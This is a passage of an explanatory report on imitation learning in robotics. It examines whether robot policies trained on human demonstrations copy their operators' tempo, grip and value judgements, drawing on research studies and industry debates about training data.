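# Do robots absorb the values and habits of their trainers?

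## How robots learn from people

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task by copying recorded behaviour, which in robotics usually comes from people. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot's arms, while a computer records the robot's sensor readings and the arms' movements. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training on many demonstrations produces a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, trace imitation learning to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, a system that mapped camera images to driving commands.

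For a long time, most engineers wrote explicit models of the arm, its contacts and the plan it should follow, instead of having robots learn from data. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeRobot* that this works in controlled settings but takes a lot of expert labour and transfers badly to messy places such as homes. Learned policies tend to improve with more data, but the data are hard to find. Chatbots could learn from the text of the internet, and nobody has a comparable archive of physical movement. In September 2026, Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of* put the largest open dataset of robots performing tasks at 3,500 hours.

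Companies pay people to record demonstrations for robots to copy, and thousands now do this for a living. Researchers still dispute how much robots can learn this way. Each person has their own tempo, grip, and sense of when a task is done well enough. Whether a robot picks up any of these traits depends on what the recordings capture and how training uses them.

### One cup of coffee

The Los Angeles Times described the work of Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee for Encord, a San Francisco startup that sells movement data to robot makers. He wears sensors on his hands and arms to make a pair of mechanical arms lift a coffee pot, pour into a mug and put the pot back in the coffee maker. He then checks for spills, empties the mug into the pot by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times. Steering a robot this way is called teleoperation, and the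 person who does it is called an operator.

While an operator pours, software records several kinds of data many times a second. *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation*, a 2025 dissertation, describes recordings that usually consist of camera images, sometimes with depth, and "proprioception", the robot's reading of its own joints and gripper. Trainers at a large training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district also capture grip force, according to The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human-collected training data*. A recording may also include a written instruction such as "pour the coffee".

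Software then cuts the recording into time steps and pairs everything the sensors registered at each step with the action that followed. In the coffee task, a pair might join an image of the pot above the mug, with the wrist at a certain angle, to a command to tilt the wrist two degrees further. At ten steps a second, a twenty-second pour would give 200 pairs, and 300 pours would give 60,000. None of the pairs includes the operator's reason for tilting the wrist.

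### What training does with the pairs

The simplest way to use the pairs is behaviour cloning: training a policy to predict the action the teacher took in each recorded situation. The objective, as the University of Washington's *intro to robot learning* gives it, is

θ* = argmax Σ log πθ(a | s), with the sum running over all pairs (s, a) in D.

D is the set of recorded pairs, each consisting of a situation s and the action a that the teacher took in it. The policy is π, and θ stands for its adjustable numbers, the weights of a neural network. The expression πθ(a | s) is the probability that the policy, with those weights, gives to action a in situation s. Σ adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over every pair. "Argmax" gives the weights that make this total largest, and θ* stands for those weights.

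Training uses the logarithm because the probability of reproducing all the recorded actions is a product of thousands of numbers, most of them small, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum that a computer can handle. It also heavily penalizes weights that give a recorded action a very low probability. If one set of weights gives the operator's two-degree tilt a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.05, the tilt adds about −0.7 to the total under the first set and about −3.0 under the second. Training moves the weights towards values that make the tilt likely.

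Arm movements are continuous quantities, and many systems use a simpler score for them. The policy outputs one predicted movement, and the engineer assumes that the teacher's real movements scatter around it in a bell curve of fixed width. The logarithm of a movement's probability density then equals a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance between prediction and movement, so maximising the sum of these logarithms is the same as minimising the sum of squared errors. *Point Policy* (2025) uses this form. Squared error works poorly on multimodal data, in which several distinct actions follow the same situation (reaching past the sugar bowl on the left, or on the right), because the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average. Many newer policies use generative models, the type of technique behind image generators, which Cadene and colleagues describe as a way to learn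 the whole spread of actions.

Cloning optimises the match with the teacher as a stand-in for success, which does not appear in the formula. A pair from the pour counts exactly as much as a pair from a needless flourish on the way back to the coffee maker. This is a technical reason to suspect that robots take on personal habits, though it leaves open how much of a habit survives in a real policy. Errors can also compound when a robot matches the teacher step by step, because a small error can bring it into a situation that nobody demonstrated, where its next prediction is worse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that, for this reason, engineers often use cloning as a first stage and then refine the policy by other means.

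A vision-language-action model is a policy built on a network already trained on images and text from the internet. That earlier training supplies some knowledge of what a mug is and what "half a cup" means, so one policy can take spoken or written requests for many tasks. ACT, a popular single-task policy, has 52 million weights and can perform well after as few as 50 demonstrations, but Cadene and colleagues say that it needs retraining whenever the conditions change. The multi-task model π0 has 3.5 billion weights. Such models train on pooled data, meaning demonstrations from several teachers in one training set. *LangForce* (2026) lists one collection that spans 22 types of robot and another with over a million recorded movements, so one operator's pours would be a tiny share of a pool that size.

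Fine-tuning is further training of an existing policy on a smaller, more specific dataset. A café might take a general policy, record a few dozen pours with its own machine and mugs, and continue training from the existing weights. The objective can stay the same; only the dataset D and the starting weights change. Hour for hour, the person who records those pours probably shapes the café's robot far more than anyone who contributed to the original data.

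In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from a score instead of a teacher's actions. It receives a reward rₜ at each step t, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total Σ γᵗrₜ, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For making coffee, the reward could be one point for a full mug and a dry counter. A robot that begins with random movements may never earn that point, which leaves nothing to reinforce. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to train a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only the finished job failed. Adding points for intermediate steps worked after 50 hours of training, but the robot's technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and produced a better technique. Even training by trial and error can therefore start from people's movements.

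### Ways of recording

Teleoperation comes in several forms. With a leader and follower rig, the operator moves one arm and the robot's arm takes up the same joint positions. Other operators hold a virtual-reality controller whose motion the gripper follows, or push a spacemouse, a kind of joystick that sets the gripper's direction and speed. These methods all produce commands the robot can execute, but each keeps a robot occupied. In kinesthetic teaching, the operator instead guides the robot's arm by hand. The robot then usually has to replay the movement alone so that the software can work out the commands and film the scene without a person's hands in view.

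A person can record a demonstration without a robot by doing the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera. *ModPack* (2026) compared this method with teleoperation. A handheld demonstration took 20 seconds and a teleoperated one 40.3. Yet the policy trained on 221 handheld demonstrations succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts, against 12 of 20 for a policy trained on 102 teleoperated ones. The paper's explanation is the "embodiment gap", the difference between the body that made the recording and the body that has to act on it. Twenty attempts per policy is a small sample, and the teleoperated policy also had torque readings to work with, so the result is at best weak evidence about the recording method alone.

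A head-mounted camera is the cheapest method of all. Yang (2026), in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, reported that a worker needs a strap, a smartphone and a list of chores. The video shows the kitchen and the worker's hands but not the force and grip behind a movement, and software still has to convert human motion into movements a robot's joints can make. Demand is still strong. Shao (2026), in *In the Race for Robot Training Data*, reported in November that the startup Memories.ai, which pays gig workers for this kind of video, says its customers include three frontier AI laboratories.

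In *How to Train Your Robots?*, a study from Stanford and UCLA, Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025) examined how the demonstration method itself changes the data by comparing hand guidance, a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse. They used one demonstrator to keep differences in personal style out of the comparison. The demonstrator practised each method equally, then gave 100 demonstrations per method for each of three tasks: opening a drawer, turning a glass upside down and pressing the pump of a sanitiser bottle. The researchers trained the same kind of policy on every batch and tested each policy 20 times.

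Hand guidance produced the best policies for the drawer and glass tasks, by a wide margin on the drawer. It did less well on the sanitiser, where replaying the recorded positions did not reproduce the force of the press, and the correction the researchers added made the recorded actions jerky. On the other two tasks, similar situations led to similar actions more consistently in the hand-guided data, while teleoperation covered a wider range of situations, both of which help a policy. A mixture of hand-guided and virtual-reality data gave success rates about 20% higher on average than data from a single method, though on the glass task it beat 100 hand-guided demonstrations by five percentage points, or one attempt in 20. For convenience, however, most of the 12 students in a companion survey would choose teleoperation to record on a large scale, though they preferred hand guidance for controlling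 the arm.

The study by Li and colleagues also models a recording as the person's own policy after a device has modified it, so what looks like a teacher's habit may come from the device. A joystick, for example, makes straight lines easy, so a robot that moves in straight lines may do so almost entirely because of the joystick. A teacher's body can also affect the recording. In tests of three hand-control devices reported in *DEX-Mouse* (2026), most of the variation within each set-up on a peg-in-hole task came from two participants, who said that their short thumbs made the required pinch difficult.

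### The people who make the recordings

China does much of this work in dedicated centres, 64 of which were operating by the end of April 2026, according to The Business Times' *From folding clothes to factory work*. At one in Hubei, Chen Wenhai, 23, wears a headset and a motion-capture suit to make an Americano through a humanoid robot that copies his movements. Mint, citing the South China Morning Post, described two other workers, a 40-year-old in Beijing who had lost her previous job and a 22-year-old student on his summer break. Elsewhere, the workers are more spread out. Tutor Intelligence, a Massachusetts company, has operators in Mexico, the Philippines and Boston for its 100 robots. Yang reported that the data firm Micro1 receives more than 160,000 hours of video a month from about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries, or about 40 hours each.

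The job is repetitive. The Beijing studio set a daily target of 160 samples and showed workers' rankings on large screens, and its leading workers passed 260. The 40-year-old said that washing dishes and wiping tables 200 times a day was her limit. Day shifts paid 120 yuan, roughly $18, and many people left within weeks. A dataset from a workplace like that will contain the movements of a changing group of workers, whether or not its owner intended it to.

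Much of the trainers' effort produces no usable data. Xinhua's *Robot "teachers" preparing China's humanoids for real-world jobs* put Chen's usable output at about three and a half hours of an eight-hour day, and Hindustan Times' *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reported three hours in eight for a coffee station in Wuhan. Reuters' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026) reported a much lower yield at a centre in Liuzhou, where a novice might get one usable movement in 300 attempts and an experienced trainer one in 50. The manager of the Shijingshan centre claims a 99% pass rate for individual collection tasks, but he is describing his own centre. These figures count different things (hours, attempts and tasks). The two coffee figures are close enough to suggest that trainers doing that kind of work normally produce usable data for less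 than half a shift.

Which recordings the operators discard matters as much as how many. Flores deletes the record when he spills, and he counts more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds as bad data. By that standard, he would keep either a hurried pour or a leisurely one if nothing spilled. Some employers also prescribe how the task is done. NDTV Profit's *How AI Companies Hiring Small Town Workers To Train Robots* described a worker in southern India who films himself folding towels, following a fixed list of hand movements, and starts over if a towel takes more than a minute.

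### Skill, habit and value judgement

A skill is what the task requires. Anyone pouring coffee must tilt the pot far enough for the coffee to flow and bring it back before the mug overflows, so a robot must learn to do the same. A habit is a regular way of doing the task that the task does not require. One operator may always swing the pot to the left of the mug and another to the right, with the same result. A value judgement ranks one good above another in a way that people could reasonably dispute. For example, stopping two centimetres below the rim puts a lower risk of scalding ahead of a fuller cup, and some customers would prefer the fuller cup.

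*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a related distinction among the policy a teacher means to convey, the imperfect one the teacher follows, and the one the robot learns. Slips are differences between the first two. Habits are harder to classify, since an operator may be unaware of the swing to the left or may think it the proper way to pour. A value judgement can be wholly deliberate, in which case a method that corrected every slip would not remove it.

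A recording shows an operator's skills, habits and values in the same form, as an action taken in a situation. If he pours slowly, for example, that may be a skill, because this pot splashes when it tips quickly. He may also do everything at that pace out of habit, or he may have decided that a dry counter is worth a longer wait. A single recording fits all three explanations. Telling them apart requires recordings made in different circumstances, such as with another pot or with a queue of customers at the counter.

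## The main positions

People who build robots disagree about whose movements to record. Some want a small number of consistent teachers, because they expect a robot to take after whoever trains it. Others want to record as many people as possible, each working in their own way. Researchers who study personalisation care less about the teachers than about the people the robot will work for, whose habits may be different. At least one company founder argues that robots get very little of their ability from copying people. Participants in this debate mostly discuss success rates and seldom mention values, though each position has consequences for values too.

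### A few consistent teachers

Shi, Chen and colleagues, who include staff of the Shanghai robot company AgiBot and researchers at the University of Hong Kong, make the fullest argument for consistency in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). They argue that the internet text and pictures used to train chatbots and image generators come in fairly standard forms, whereas robot datasets consist of continuous motion, which is "highly sensitive to teleoperator behaviors". Two operators can finish the same task but produce recordings with different statistical patterns because of their habits, skill levels and chance.

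The group distinguishes differences in route from differences in speed. In a simple test task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target and can approach the block from the left or the right. Each route is a real strategy, so the group wants the policy to learn both. Operators may also follow the same route at different speeds, which the group regards as noise. Many current policies predict a short run of upcoming movements at once. If two recordings show the same camera image, but one operator covers ten centimetres in the next second and the other covers four, the policy has no basis for predicting one run of movements over the other. The group evens out the speeds without changing the routes, and reports that this improved its robot's performance.

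They also criticize adding data indiscriminately. OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, performed better after its developers removed DROID, a dataset from 564 scenes in 52 buildings. This result is only suggestive, since DROID varies in its objects, rooms and camera angles as well as its operators. AgiBot's own dataset was collected more strictly, with over a million recordings from one type of robot, skilled operators and a fixed checking procedure. OpenDriveLab's *Open-sourcing GO-1* (2025), written by the team behind the model in these experiments, says that engineers instinctively blame the model when a robot is inaccurate. It adds that some of the team's own hardest lessons came from the whole process, from hardware setup and data collection to deployment.

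An operator's way of working can spoil a recording without leaving a visible flaw. *机器人低质数据泛滥* ("A flood of low-quality robot data"; Peng, 2026) describes a test by the Chinese data company Mifeng in which a robot had to pick up a block that lay outside its initial camera view. In one version, operators looked directly at the block and steered the arm straight to it. Nothing in the recording explained the movement, and the trained model was right about half the time, roughly what chance would give. In the other version, operators saw only what the robot saw and located the block before they moved. Accuracy rose to 100%. Mifeng sells robot data, so it benefits when buyers worry about quality, but the finding is what one would expect from behaviour cloning, which can only link an action to something in the recorded situation. The result gives those who favour consistency a reason to hold all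 operators to one procedure.

Operators may be repetitive even without such a procedure. According to *FieldGen* (2025), they settle into stereotyped motions even when told to vary them, but large datasets still contain clusters of distinct behaviour that make learning harder. The paper's remedy is to have software generate much of the motion, which would reduce each operator's influence without requiring a company to find a few ideal operators.

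### Many people, working in their own way

Proponents of broad training data point out that a robot sold to households, unlike one working at a single café counter, will encounter kitchens, mugs and owners that no dataset includes. Every teleoperated recording requires a robot, an operator, a designed task and a controlled setting, which limits such data to "a narrow slice of real-world interaction diversity", according to *HumanScale* (2026).

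*TRIP-Bag* (Myers, Yamsani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed teleoperation system that fits in a suitcase. The researchers, at the University of Illinois, built it to collect more varied data, arguing that fixed laboratory systems limit both the range of settings and the ways people handle objects. It weighs 29.8 kg, takes an experienced operator about 200 seconds to set up, and has travelled overseas as checked luggage. The researchers collected 1,238 demonstrations in 22 places. They also recorded ten people who had never steered a robot before and had prepared by watching a three-minute video. By that reasoning, a novice with an unusual grip contributes something that laboratory data lack, and the plot of where users handled a toy egg does show a separate cluster of points for each person.

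Large pools of training data have a fairly good record so far. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that training sets have grown from 130,000 recordings for an early model, RT-1, to tens of thousands of hours for recent ones. One of these, LingBot-VLA, improved steadily as its data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. For another, π0.5, data from other robots and places were important for performance in homes it had never seen. Neither result separates the effect of more people from the effect of more rooms and objects.

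Spirit AI, a Beijing startup, makes the most combative version of the argument, titling its 2026 report on its Spirit v1.5 model *Clean data is the enemy of great robot foundation models*. According to the model's release announcement, *RoboChallenge's Top-Ranked Embodied AI Model Goes Open Source* (2026), operators receive a goal but no script, so one session may include grasping, twisting, opening a container and recovering from a mistake. The company thinks that a model trained on such sessions learns how skills connect, while scripted demonstrations would teach it isolated behaviours. Fernando Flores deletes the recording when he spills coffee, which would remove some of the data Spirit AI wants to keep.

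Spirit AI compared models trained on scripted data with models trained on the same amount of unscripted data. It says that the models with unscripted data needed significantly less time to master new tasks during fine-tuning, and it concludes that "task diversity, rather than task purity" drives progress. In the company's funding announcement of February 2026, its chief scientist, Yang Gao, said, "Dirty data is the key to scaling VLA models." Messy data are also cheaper for the company, which claims that its wearable recording devices cut costs by 90% compared with teleoperation. However, unscripted sessions differ from scripted ones in their tasks, objects and order of steps as well as in personal style, so the test supports variety in general but does not show whether differences between operators contributed to the improvement.

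Spirit v1.5 has had mixed results on real robots. In January 2026, eHangzhou's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026) reported that it ranked first on RoboChallenge, a set of 30 tasks, with a success rate of 50.33%, ahead of π0.5. In August, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *XPolicyLab*, published standings from a different test with 18 tasks and 180 attempts per model. π0.5 came first with a success rate of 12.8%, while Spirit v1.5 succeeded once, a rate of 0.6%. The models differ in design as well as training data, so neither ranking can settle whether clean data are an enemy, but the second makes the first look like weak support for that slogan.

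### The people the robot works for

Advocates of consistency and of breadth both judge a robot mainly by whether it finishes the task. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, consider this too low a standard for a home robot, which must also suit "the preferences, habits, and constraints of individual users". Someone who asks for a mug on the table may want the handle facing outward, or the mug in a particular spot. A robot that ignores this would still pass most existing tests, which check only that the mug has reached the table.

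Li and colleagues define a preference as something separate from the goal. Many movements would complete the task, and the preference picks out the ones that this user would accept. They distinguish three types:

- A motion preference constrains the path, for example by keeping the arm and the mug away from one area of the table.
- A skill preference changes how the robot carries out a step, such as turning the mug so that the handle faces outward.
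- A user profile guides the choice of objects and places. If the user "prefers to protect table surfaces", the robot should put the mug on a coaster.

The preference for using a coaster comes closest to a value judgement, since it puts keeping the table unmarked ahead of finishing the job slightly faster. The preference for avoiding part of the table could be a habit or a value judgement, depending on the user's reason.

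In their set-up the robot's policy has the form

π(aₜ | Iₜᵃᵍᵉⁿᵗ, Iₜʰᵃⁿᵈ, ℓ_task ∥ ℓ_pref).

Here aₜ is the action at step t, the two I terms are images from a camera overlooking the scene and a camera on the robot's hand, and ℓ_task ∥ ℓ_pref is the request followed by the preference, both in ordinary words. Because the policy also receives the user's preference, a robot with the same weights could in principle place the mug differently in two households. A teacher's habit would then be one option among several rather than the way the robot always does the job.

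The benchmark contains 37 preferences in a simulated environment. Fifteen people rated how plausible the preferences were in real life and gave them an average of 8.35 out of 10. That is reassuring, but the selection is narrow because every preference has to be expressible in words, leave the goal unchanged and allow automatic scoring. The researchers exclude preferences that a robot would have to infer from its past dealings with someone, which probably rules out many habits that people have never put into words. The demonstrations also reflect little of any particular teacher's style, because the researchers recorded one person performing each skill, extracted the main positions of the arm, and had a motion planner generate many variations. The benchmark therefore tests whether robots can follow a stated preference, which current models struggle to do without further training. It provides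 much weaker evidence about whether robots silently pick up a preference from the person who trained them.

### Ability without imitation

Gordon (2026), in *China’s robotics sector is split on how to best train machines*, reported for Fortune that two founders of Chinese robotics companies argued about training robots on human behavior at a conference in Macau on 2 December 2026. Tianlan Shao, who runs Mech-Mind Robotics, said, "It's a hoax that robots learn from human behavior." He thought it arrogant to assume that people are the best model for a machine. He said people once believed that a chess program had to study human players, and that this turned out to be largely wrong. When a robot does something amazing, in his view, "99% of their ability" does not come from copying.

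Michael Hsu, the founder of PaXini AI, disagreed. He called learning from recorded human actions the "fastest way" to train a machine and reinforcement learning "a very slow way". Hsu's business may benefit from demand for better recordings, because PaXini makes touch sensors and ordinary video of people doesn't capture touch. Shao's company, Mech-Mind, can do well without recordings of people. It supplies 3D cameras and software that let industrial robots see, and Shao said it had delivered more than 30,000 units.

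Some good examples support Shao's position. Understanding AI reports that Google DeepMind trained a program entirely by having it play Go against itself, and that the program became better than the best human players. The same idea works for some physical skills. The robot company Figure taught its humanoid to walk by having a virtual copy practise in a physics simulator. Nobody had to demonstrate each step, and the virtual robot could fall as often as necessary without breaking anything.

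Zhang Heng, a co-founder of the simulation company Motphys, told Peng that the same approach can extend well beyond walking. His company starts with a small amount of real data, multiplies it in a simulator, trains by reinforcement learning and then moves the policy to a real robot. He expects recordings from real robots to make up a shrinking share of training data. Zhang has a commercial interest in this view because his company sells simulators. Simulators handle rigid objects such as robot arms quite well, but they are much less accurate with liquids and cloth. This is a serious weakness for tasks such as pouring coffee and folding towels, which people now record by the thousand.

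Household tasks also lack the exact rules and undisputed winner of chess and Go, so someone has to decide what counts as doing them well. Gordon notes that the industry mostly limits reinforcement learning to movement and balance, while imitation is still the main way to train humanoids. Even in the 2017 hammering experiment, a few human demonstrations made trial and error much faster. Shao offered no measurement to support his 99%, and it is hard to see how anyone would divide a robot's ability into percentages by source.

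The system he proposes is more moderate than his slogan. He would use general-purpose language models for perception and reasoning, with separate lower layers that train themselves to grasp, push, open things or use chopsticks. An operator's tempo and grip would matter little in such a robot, but its values would still have to come from somewhere. The language model would bring assumptions from its training. The engineer who wrote the reward for pouring coffee would also be a kind of teacher, because they would decide how heavily to penalize a spill compared with a slow pour.

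### Which positions fit together

Consistency and breadth conflict less than they seem to, because data can come from many places without coming from many people. Shi and colleagues strongly favour varied places. They drew three training sets of equal size from AgiBot's data, fine-tuned a model on each, and scored the results on a scale where 1 is a perfect performance. The model trained on a small number of scenes averaged 0.33, and the one trained on the tasks most relevant to the test averaged 0.36. The one trained on a random sample from every task, with the full range of scenes, averaged 0.46. A company could follow this advice by sending a few well-trained operators to many kitchens and asking them to keep a similar pace. That would satisfy Shi's group entirely but Myers's group only in part, since Myers's group also wants the variety that new users bring.

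Spirit AI cares more about data quality than its slogan implies. Its chief executive, Han Fengtao, told a conference in June that collecting high-quality data was a priority, according to Qazinform's *China’s Spirit AI develops robot software for broader industrial use*. A recording can be unscripted and still be accurate, well lit and complete. In Mifeng's block test, the camera missed the reason for the movement, a defect that nobody in this debate would defend.

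Another compromise is to label the training data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* describes systems that learn from failed attempts because the policy receives a label for how good each attempt was. In X-VLA, the model receives a learned signal for the dataset and robot behind each example, which helps it handle sources that would otherwise contradict each other. Engineers could presumably label operators in the same way, so that the policy could learn from all of them without treating a fast pour and a slow one as contradictory.

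Fitting a robot to its users is easy to combine with breadth, at least in theory, because each café or household can fine-tune a policy that a developer has trained on a large pool. Gao told the June conference that more initial training data could reduce the additional training needed for new tasks, which would make this tailoring cheaper. Fitting a robot to its users is harder to combine with consistency, because a uniform team of operators may produce a capable robot with a very definite style, which a customer who dislikes it has to undo. But if the consistent teachers work in the customer's own café, the same training satisfies both positions.

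A robot can also practise after copying, and the reward can include what a user wants. *LIBERO-PeRM* produces continuous scores for many preferences, such as how far the arm stayed from a forbidden object, and suggests using them as training feedback. Shao's claim in its strongest form is incompatible with all of these combinations. If copying accounts for almost none of a robot's ability, then who demonstrates makes little difference to that ability, and China's data centres are largely a waste of money. A robot could still pick up a teacher's style from the remaining 1%, since style and ability need not have the same source.

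### Where they part

The remaining dispute is partly factual. The argument for choosing teachers carefully depends on a policy copying a good deal from a single person, including things the task does not require. A policy seems likely to copy tempo, because every recording contains it. It may not copy grip, route and order of steps in the same way, and it might not learn an operator's occasional habits at all.

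The positions also imply different expectations about pooled data. A policy trained on a fast operator and a slow one could settle on a middle speed, switch between the two speeds, or adopt whichever is more common. Shi's group fears that mixed data will confuse the policy, whereas advocates of breadth expect it to make the robot more adaptable. Testing whether additional teachers make a robot more capable requires experiments that change the number of people while keeping the places, tasks and amount of data the same.

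Value judgements are harder to trace than speed, because a slow pour looks the same whether it comes from care or habit. None of the four positions includes evidence that a robot has learned the judgement behind a movement.

Supporters of tailoring need to establish how many demonstrations a household must supply, and whether a robot that learns one family's customs becomes worse at everything else. Supporters of practice likewise need to show that trial and error removes a teacher's mannerisms. It might, but a reward based only on a full mug and a dry counter doesn't discourage a harmless flourish unless the flourish takes extra time and the reward penalizes that.

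The remaining disagreement is about whose preferences a robot should follow, which experiments can inform but not settle. The operator, the employer who wrote the instructions, the company that chose the data and the person drinking the coffee may all want the job done differently. Shi's group would remove differences in speed as noise, but a customer with shaky hands may need a slow pour. *LIBERO-PeRM* gives priority to the user's stated wishes and includes tests in which preferences conflict with one another or with the task.

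## Which habits of a single teacher a robot copies

The simplest case is a robot with only one teacher. If it copied little from that person, companies would have less reason to choose teachers carefully. There is good reason to expect a robot trained by behaviour cloning to copy a lot, and experiments support this for tempo, at least in simulation. The evidence is weaker for grip, route and order of steps, and the robot doesn't pick up everything its teacher does.

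### Why training preserves habits

Let p(a | s) be the probability that the teacher takes action a in situation s. With plenty of recordings, the average score that behaviour cloning tries to raise is

E[log πθ(a | s)] = −H(p) − KL(p ‖ πθ).

E is the average over recorded pairs. H(p) measures how unpredictable the teacher is and doesn't depend on the policy's weights. KL(p ‖ πθ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the highest-scoring policy takes each action as often as the teacher does. The formula doesn't distinguish the movements that get coffee into the mug from those that merely accompany them.

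If an operator swings the pot to the left of the mug nine times in ten and to the right the tenth time, a policy that gives the left side a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.33 on average. A policy with no preference scores −0.69, even though it might fill just as many mugs. A policy that goes left 99% of the time scores −0.47, so training discourages exaggerating the habit as well as dropping it. With the simpler squared-error score, however, if every swing is three centimetres wide, the best single prediction is 2.4 centimetres to the left every time, a weaker version of the habit that the operator never showed.

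The formula assumes unlimited recordings and a network flexible enough to match the teacher, but real datasets are small. If an operator adds a flourish to one pour in fifty, a set of 50 demonstrations would contain it about once, and the trained robot might never show it. The match also holds only in situations that the teacher visited. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that an early error can take the robot to a state that the teacher rarely reached. An odd movement there may not be copied from the teacher.

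Some engineers rely on this kind of copying. The method in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) first trains a policy until it converges, so that it reproduces the different strategies in its demonstrations, including clumsy ones. The researchers then use the robot's successes and failures to identify the unreliable human strategies, a step that would be pointless if policies dropped bad habits on their own.

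### Operators have recognisable styles

A robot can copy a person's style only if that style shows up in the recordings. The novices who tried the suitcase robot built by Myers and colleagues each handled the toy egg in their own zone, but one user's zone also shifted between rooms. The researchers attributed this shift mostly to the height and position of the equipment, which changed the person's posture. Some differences that look like personal style may therefore come from how the equipment was set up.

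Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) used these differences as a security check in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*. They wanted to detect an impostor who takes over a remote robot in the middle of a job. Ten people moved a virtual ring over a series of pegs, using a controller that pushed back against the hand. Each person practised 10 to 15 times and then did the task five times. The researchers used four of these five trials to build a statistical model of how that person carried, inserted and pulled out the ring, based on velocity, orientation and force. They tested whether the models could identify who had done the remaining trial.

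The method identified the right person 70% of the time from one second of movement and almost 80% of the time from five seconds, compared with 10% for guessing. It did better on recordings from a surgical robot, where one second identified the right person among seven in 93% of cases for suturing and among five in 81% of cases for tying knots. Experienced users of the surgical robot were about as recognisable as less experienced ones, with an average precision of 89% against 88%, which suggests that practice doesn't remove personal style. But each person's data came from a single day. Yan and colleagues warn that fatigue, stress and growing skill may change how someone moves, and some participants drifted from their earlier pattern as they lost patience. The results show that differences between people are stable over an hour or so, but not whether people would still be recognisable a month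 later.

Robomimic, a public collection of demonstrations for simulated robots, has more recordings per person. For each task, six operators gave 50 demonstrations each by remote control. The collection labels two of them Better (experienced), two Okay (adequate) and two Worse (inexperienced). In *WARPD* (2024), a network compressed all 300 demonstrations of one task, lifting an object, into short numerical codes. When plotted in two dimensions, the codes began to form clusters matching the six operators, although the network had no information about who made each recording. This evidence is a judgement from a plot rather than a measured error rate, but it does show that a network can pick up personal differences without being trained to.

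Beginners also share many habits. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration Sidetracks*, studied 40 passers-by in a university building who each steered a robot arm to pick up a jar and pour a topping onto ice cream. The researchers marked four kinds of detour: trying out the controls, making mistakes, moving back and forth to line up the gripper, and stopping for at least a second. These detours made up about 48% of the recorded time, even though 33 of the 40 people completed the task. They often clustered around changes of step, such as from grasping the jar to lifting it. In 75% of the recorded moments, people moved the arm in only one way at a time, probably in large part because they were using a game controller. A robot trained on such recordings would copy habits common to beginners using a game controller rather than those of any one teacher.

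### Tempo and pauses

The best evidence that these differences pass into a robot comes from Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*. They trained policies on robomimic's Square task, in which a simulated arm picks up a square nut and places it on a rod. Some policies learned only from the two Better operators and others only from the two Worse ones. They measured the time from grasping the nut to success, counting only attempts that needed a single grasp so that dropped nuts could not account for the difference.

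The Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better operators over this part of the task, and the policies trained on them took 1.95 times as long as the policies trained on the Better operators. The policies therefore closely copied the slower teachers' pace, and perhaps slightly exaggerated it. The exaggeration is doubtful because the 95% intervals overlap (1.57 to 1.91 for the people, 1.84 to 2.06 for the policies).

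Guo and colleagues also trained policies on 40 demonstrations from one operator at a time. The median time to success was 7.6 and 11.2 seconds for the policies of the two operators robomimic labels Better, 16.8 and 14.1 for those of the Okay pair, and 18.5 and 18.8 for those of the Worse pair. Even within the Better pair, one policy took nearly 50% longer than the other. These figures come from three training runs per operator, so small gaps mean little, but the ordering is consistent with each policy taking its speed from its teacher.

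The Worse operators may have been slow on this task because they had not mastered the controls, in which case the robot copied a lack of skill rather than a preference for working slowly. Nothing in the training objective suggests that a robot would treat deliberate slowness differently, since the recorded commands would look much the same. But the robomimic results cannot confirm this. Another limitation is that the policies in the main experiment received exact object positions from a simulator instead of camera images.

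Tempo and pausing are at least partly separate habits, since a person can be slow without stopping much. Guo and colleagues counted a pause whenever the arm stayed almost still for at least half a second. On Square, the Worse operators spent 5% and 11% of their time in pauses, and the Better ones 5% and 2%. Removing the near-still moments only reduced the ratio between the two groups' recording lengths from 1.93 to 1.81.

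The policies paused more than their teachers. Those trained on 100 demonstrations from the Worse pair were paused 22% of the time, against 8% for those trained on the Better pair. The comparison with the teachers isn't quite fair, because the policies' figures include failed attempts, in which a stuck robot may sit still for a long time. But failure can't be the whole explanation. When the training set grew from 24 to 100 demonstrations by the Worse operators, the policies' pauses increased from 16% to 22% of their time, even though their success rate within 100 seconds rose from about 10% to 52%.

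The reason may be that a person stops to think or look and then moves again, but the recording shows only an arm that is still and later moves. For most of the pause, the next recorded action is to stay still. The policies had some memory of recent steps, but the researchers cleared it every half second, so a policy could not tell that it had already waited two seconds. This makes the start of a pause easier for the robot to copy than the end.

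### Grip, route and order of steps

The same study has some evidence about grip. The Worse operators let go of the nut and grasped it again in about 19% of their Square demonstrations, compared with 2% for the Better operators. Policies trained on the Worse operators' demonstrations did so in 27% of attempts, and those trained on the Better operators' did so in 9%. The policies' figures again include failures, and a second grasp usually corrects a mistake rather than reflecting a preference. Still, the robots with clumsier teachers also regrasped more often.

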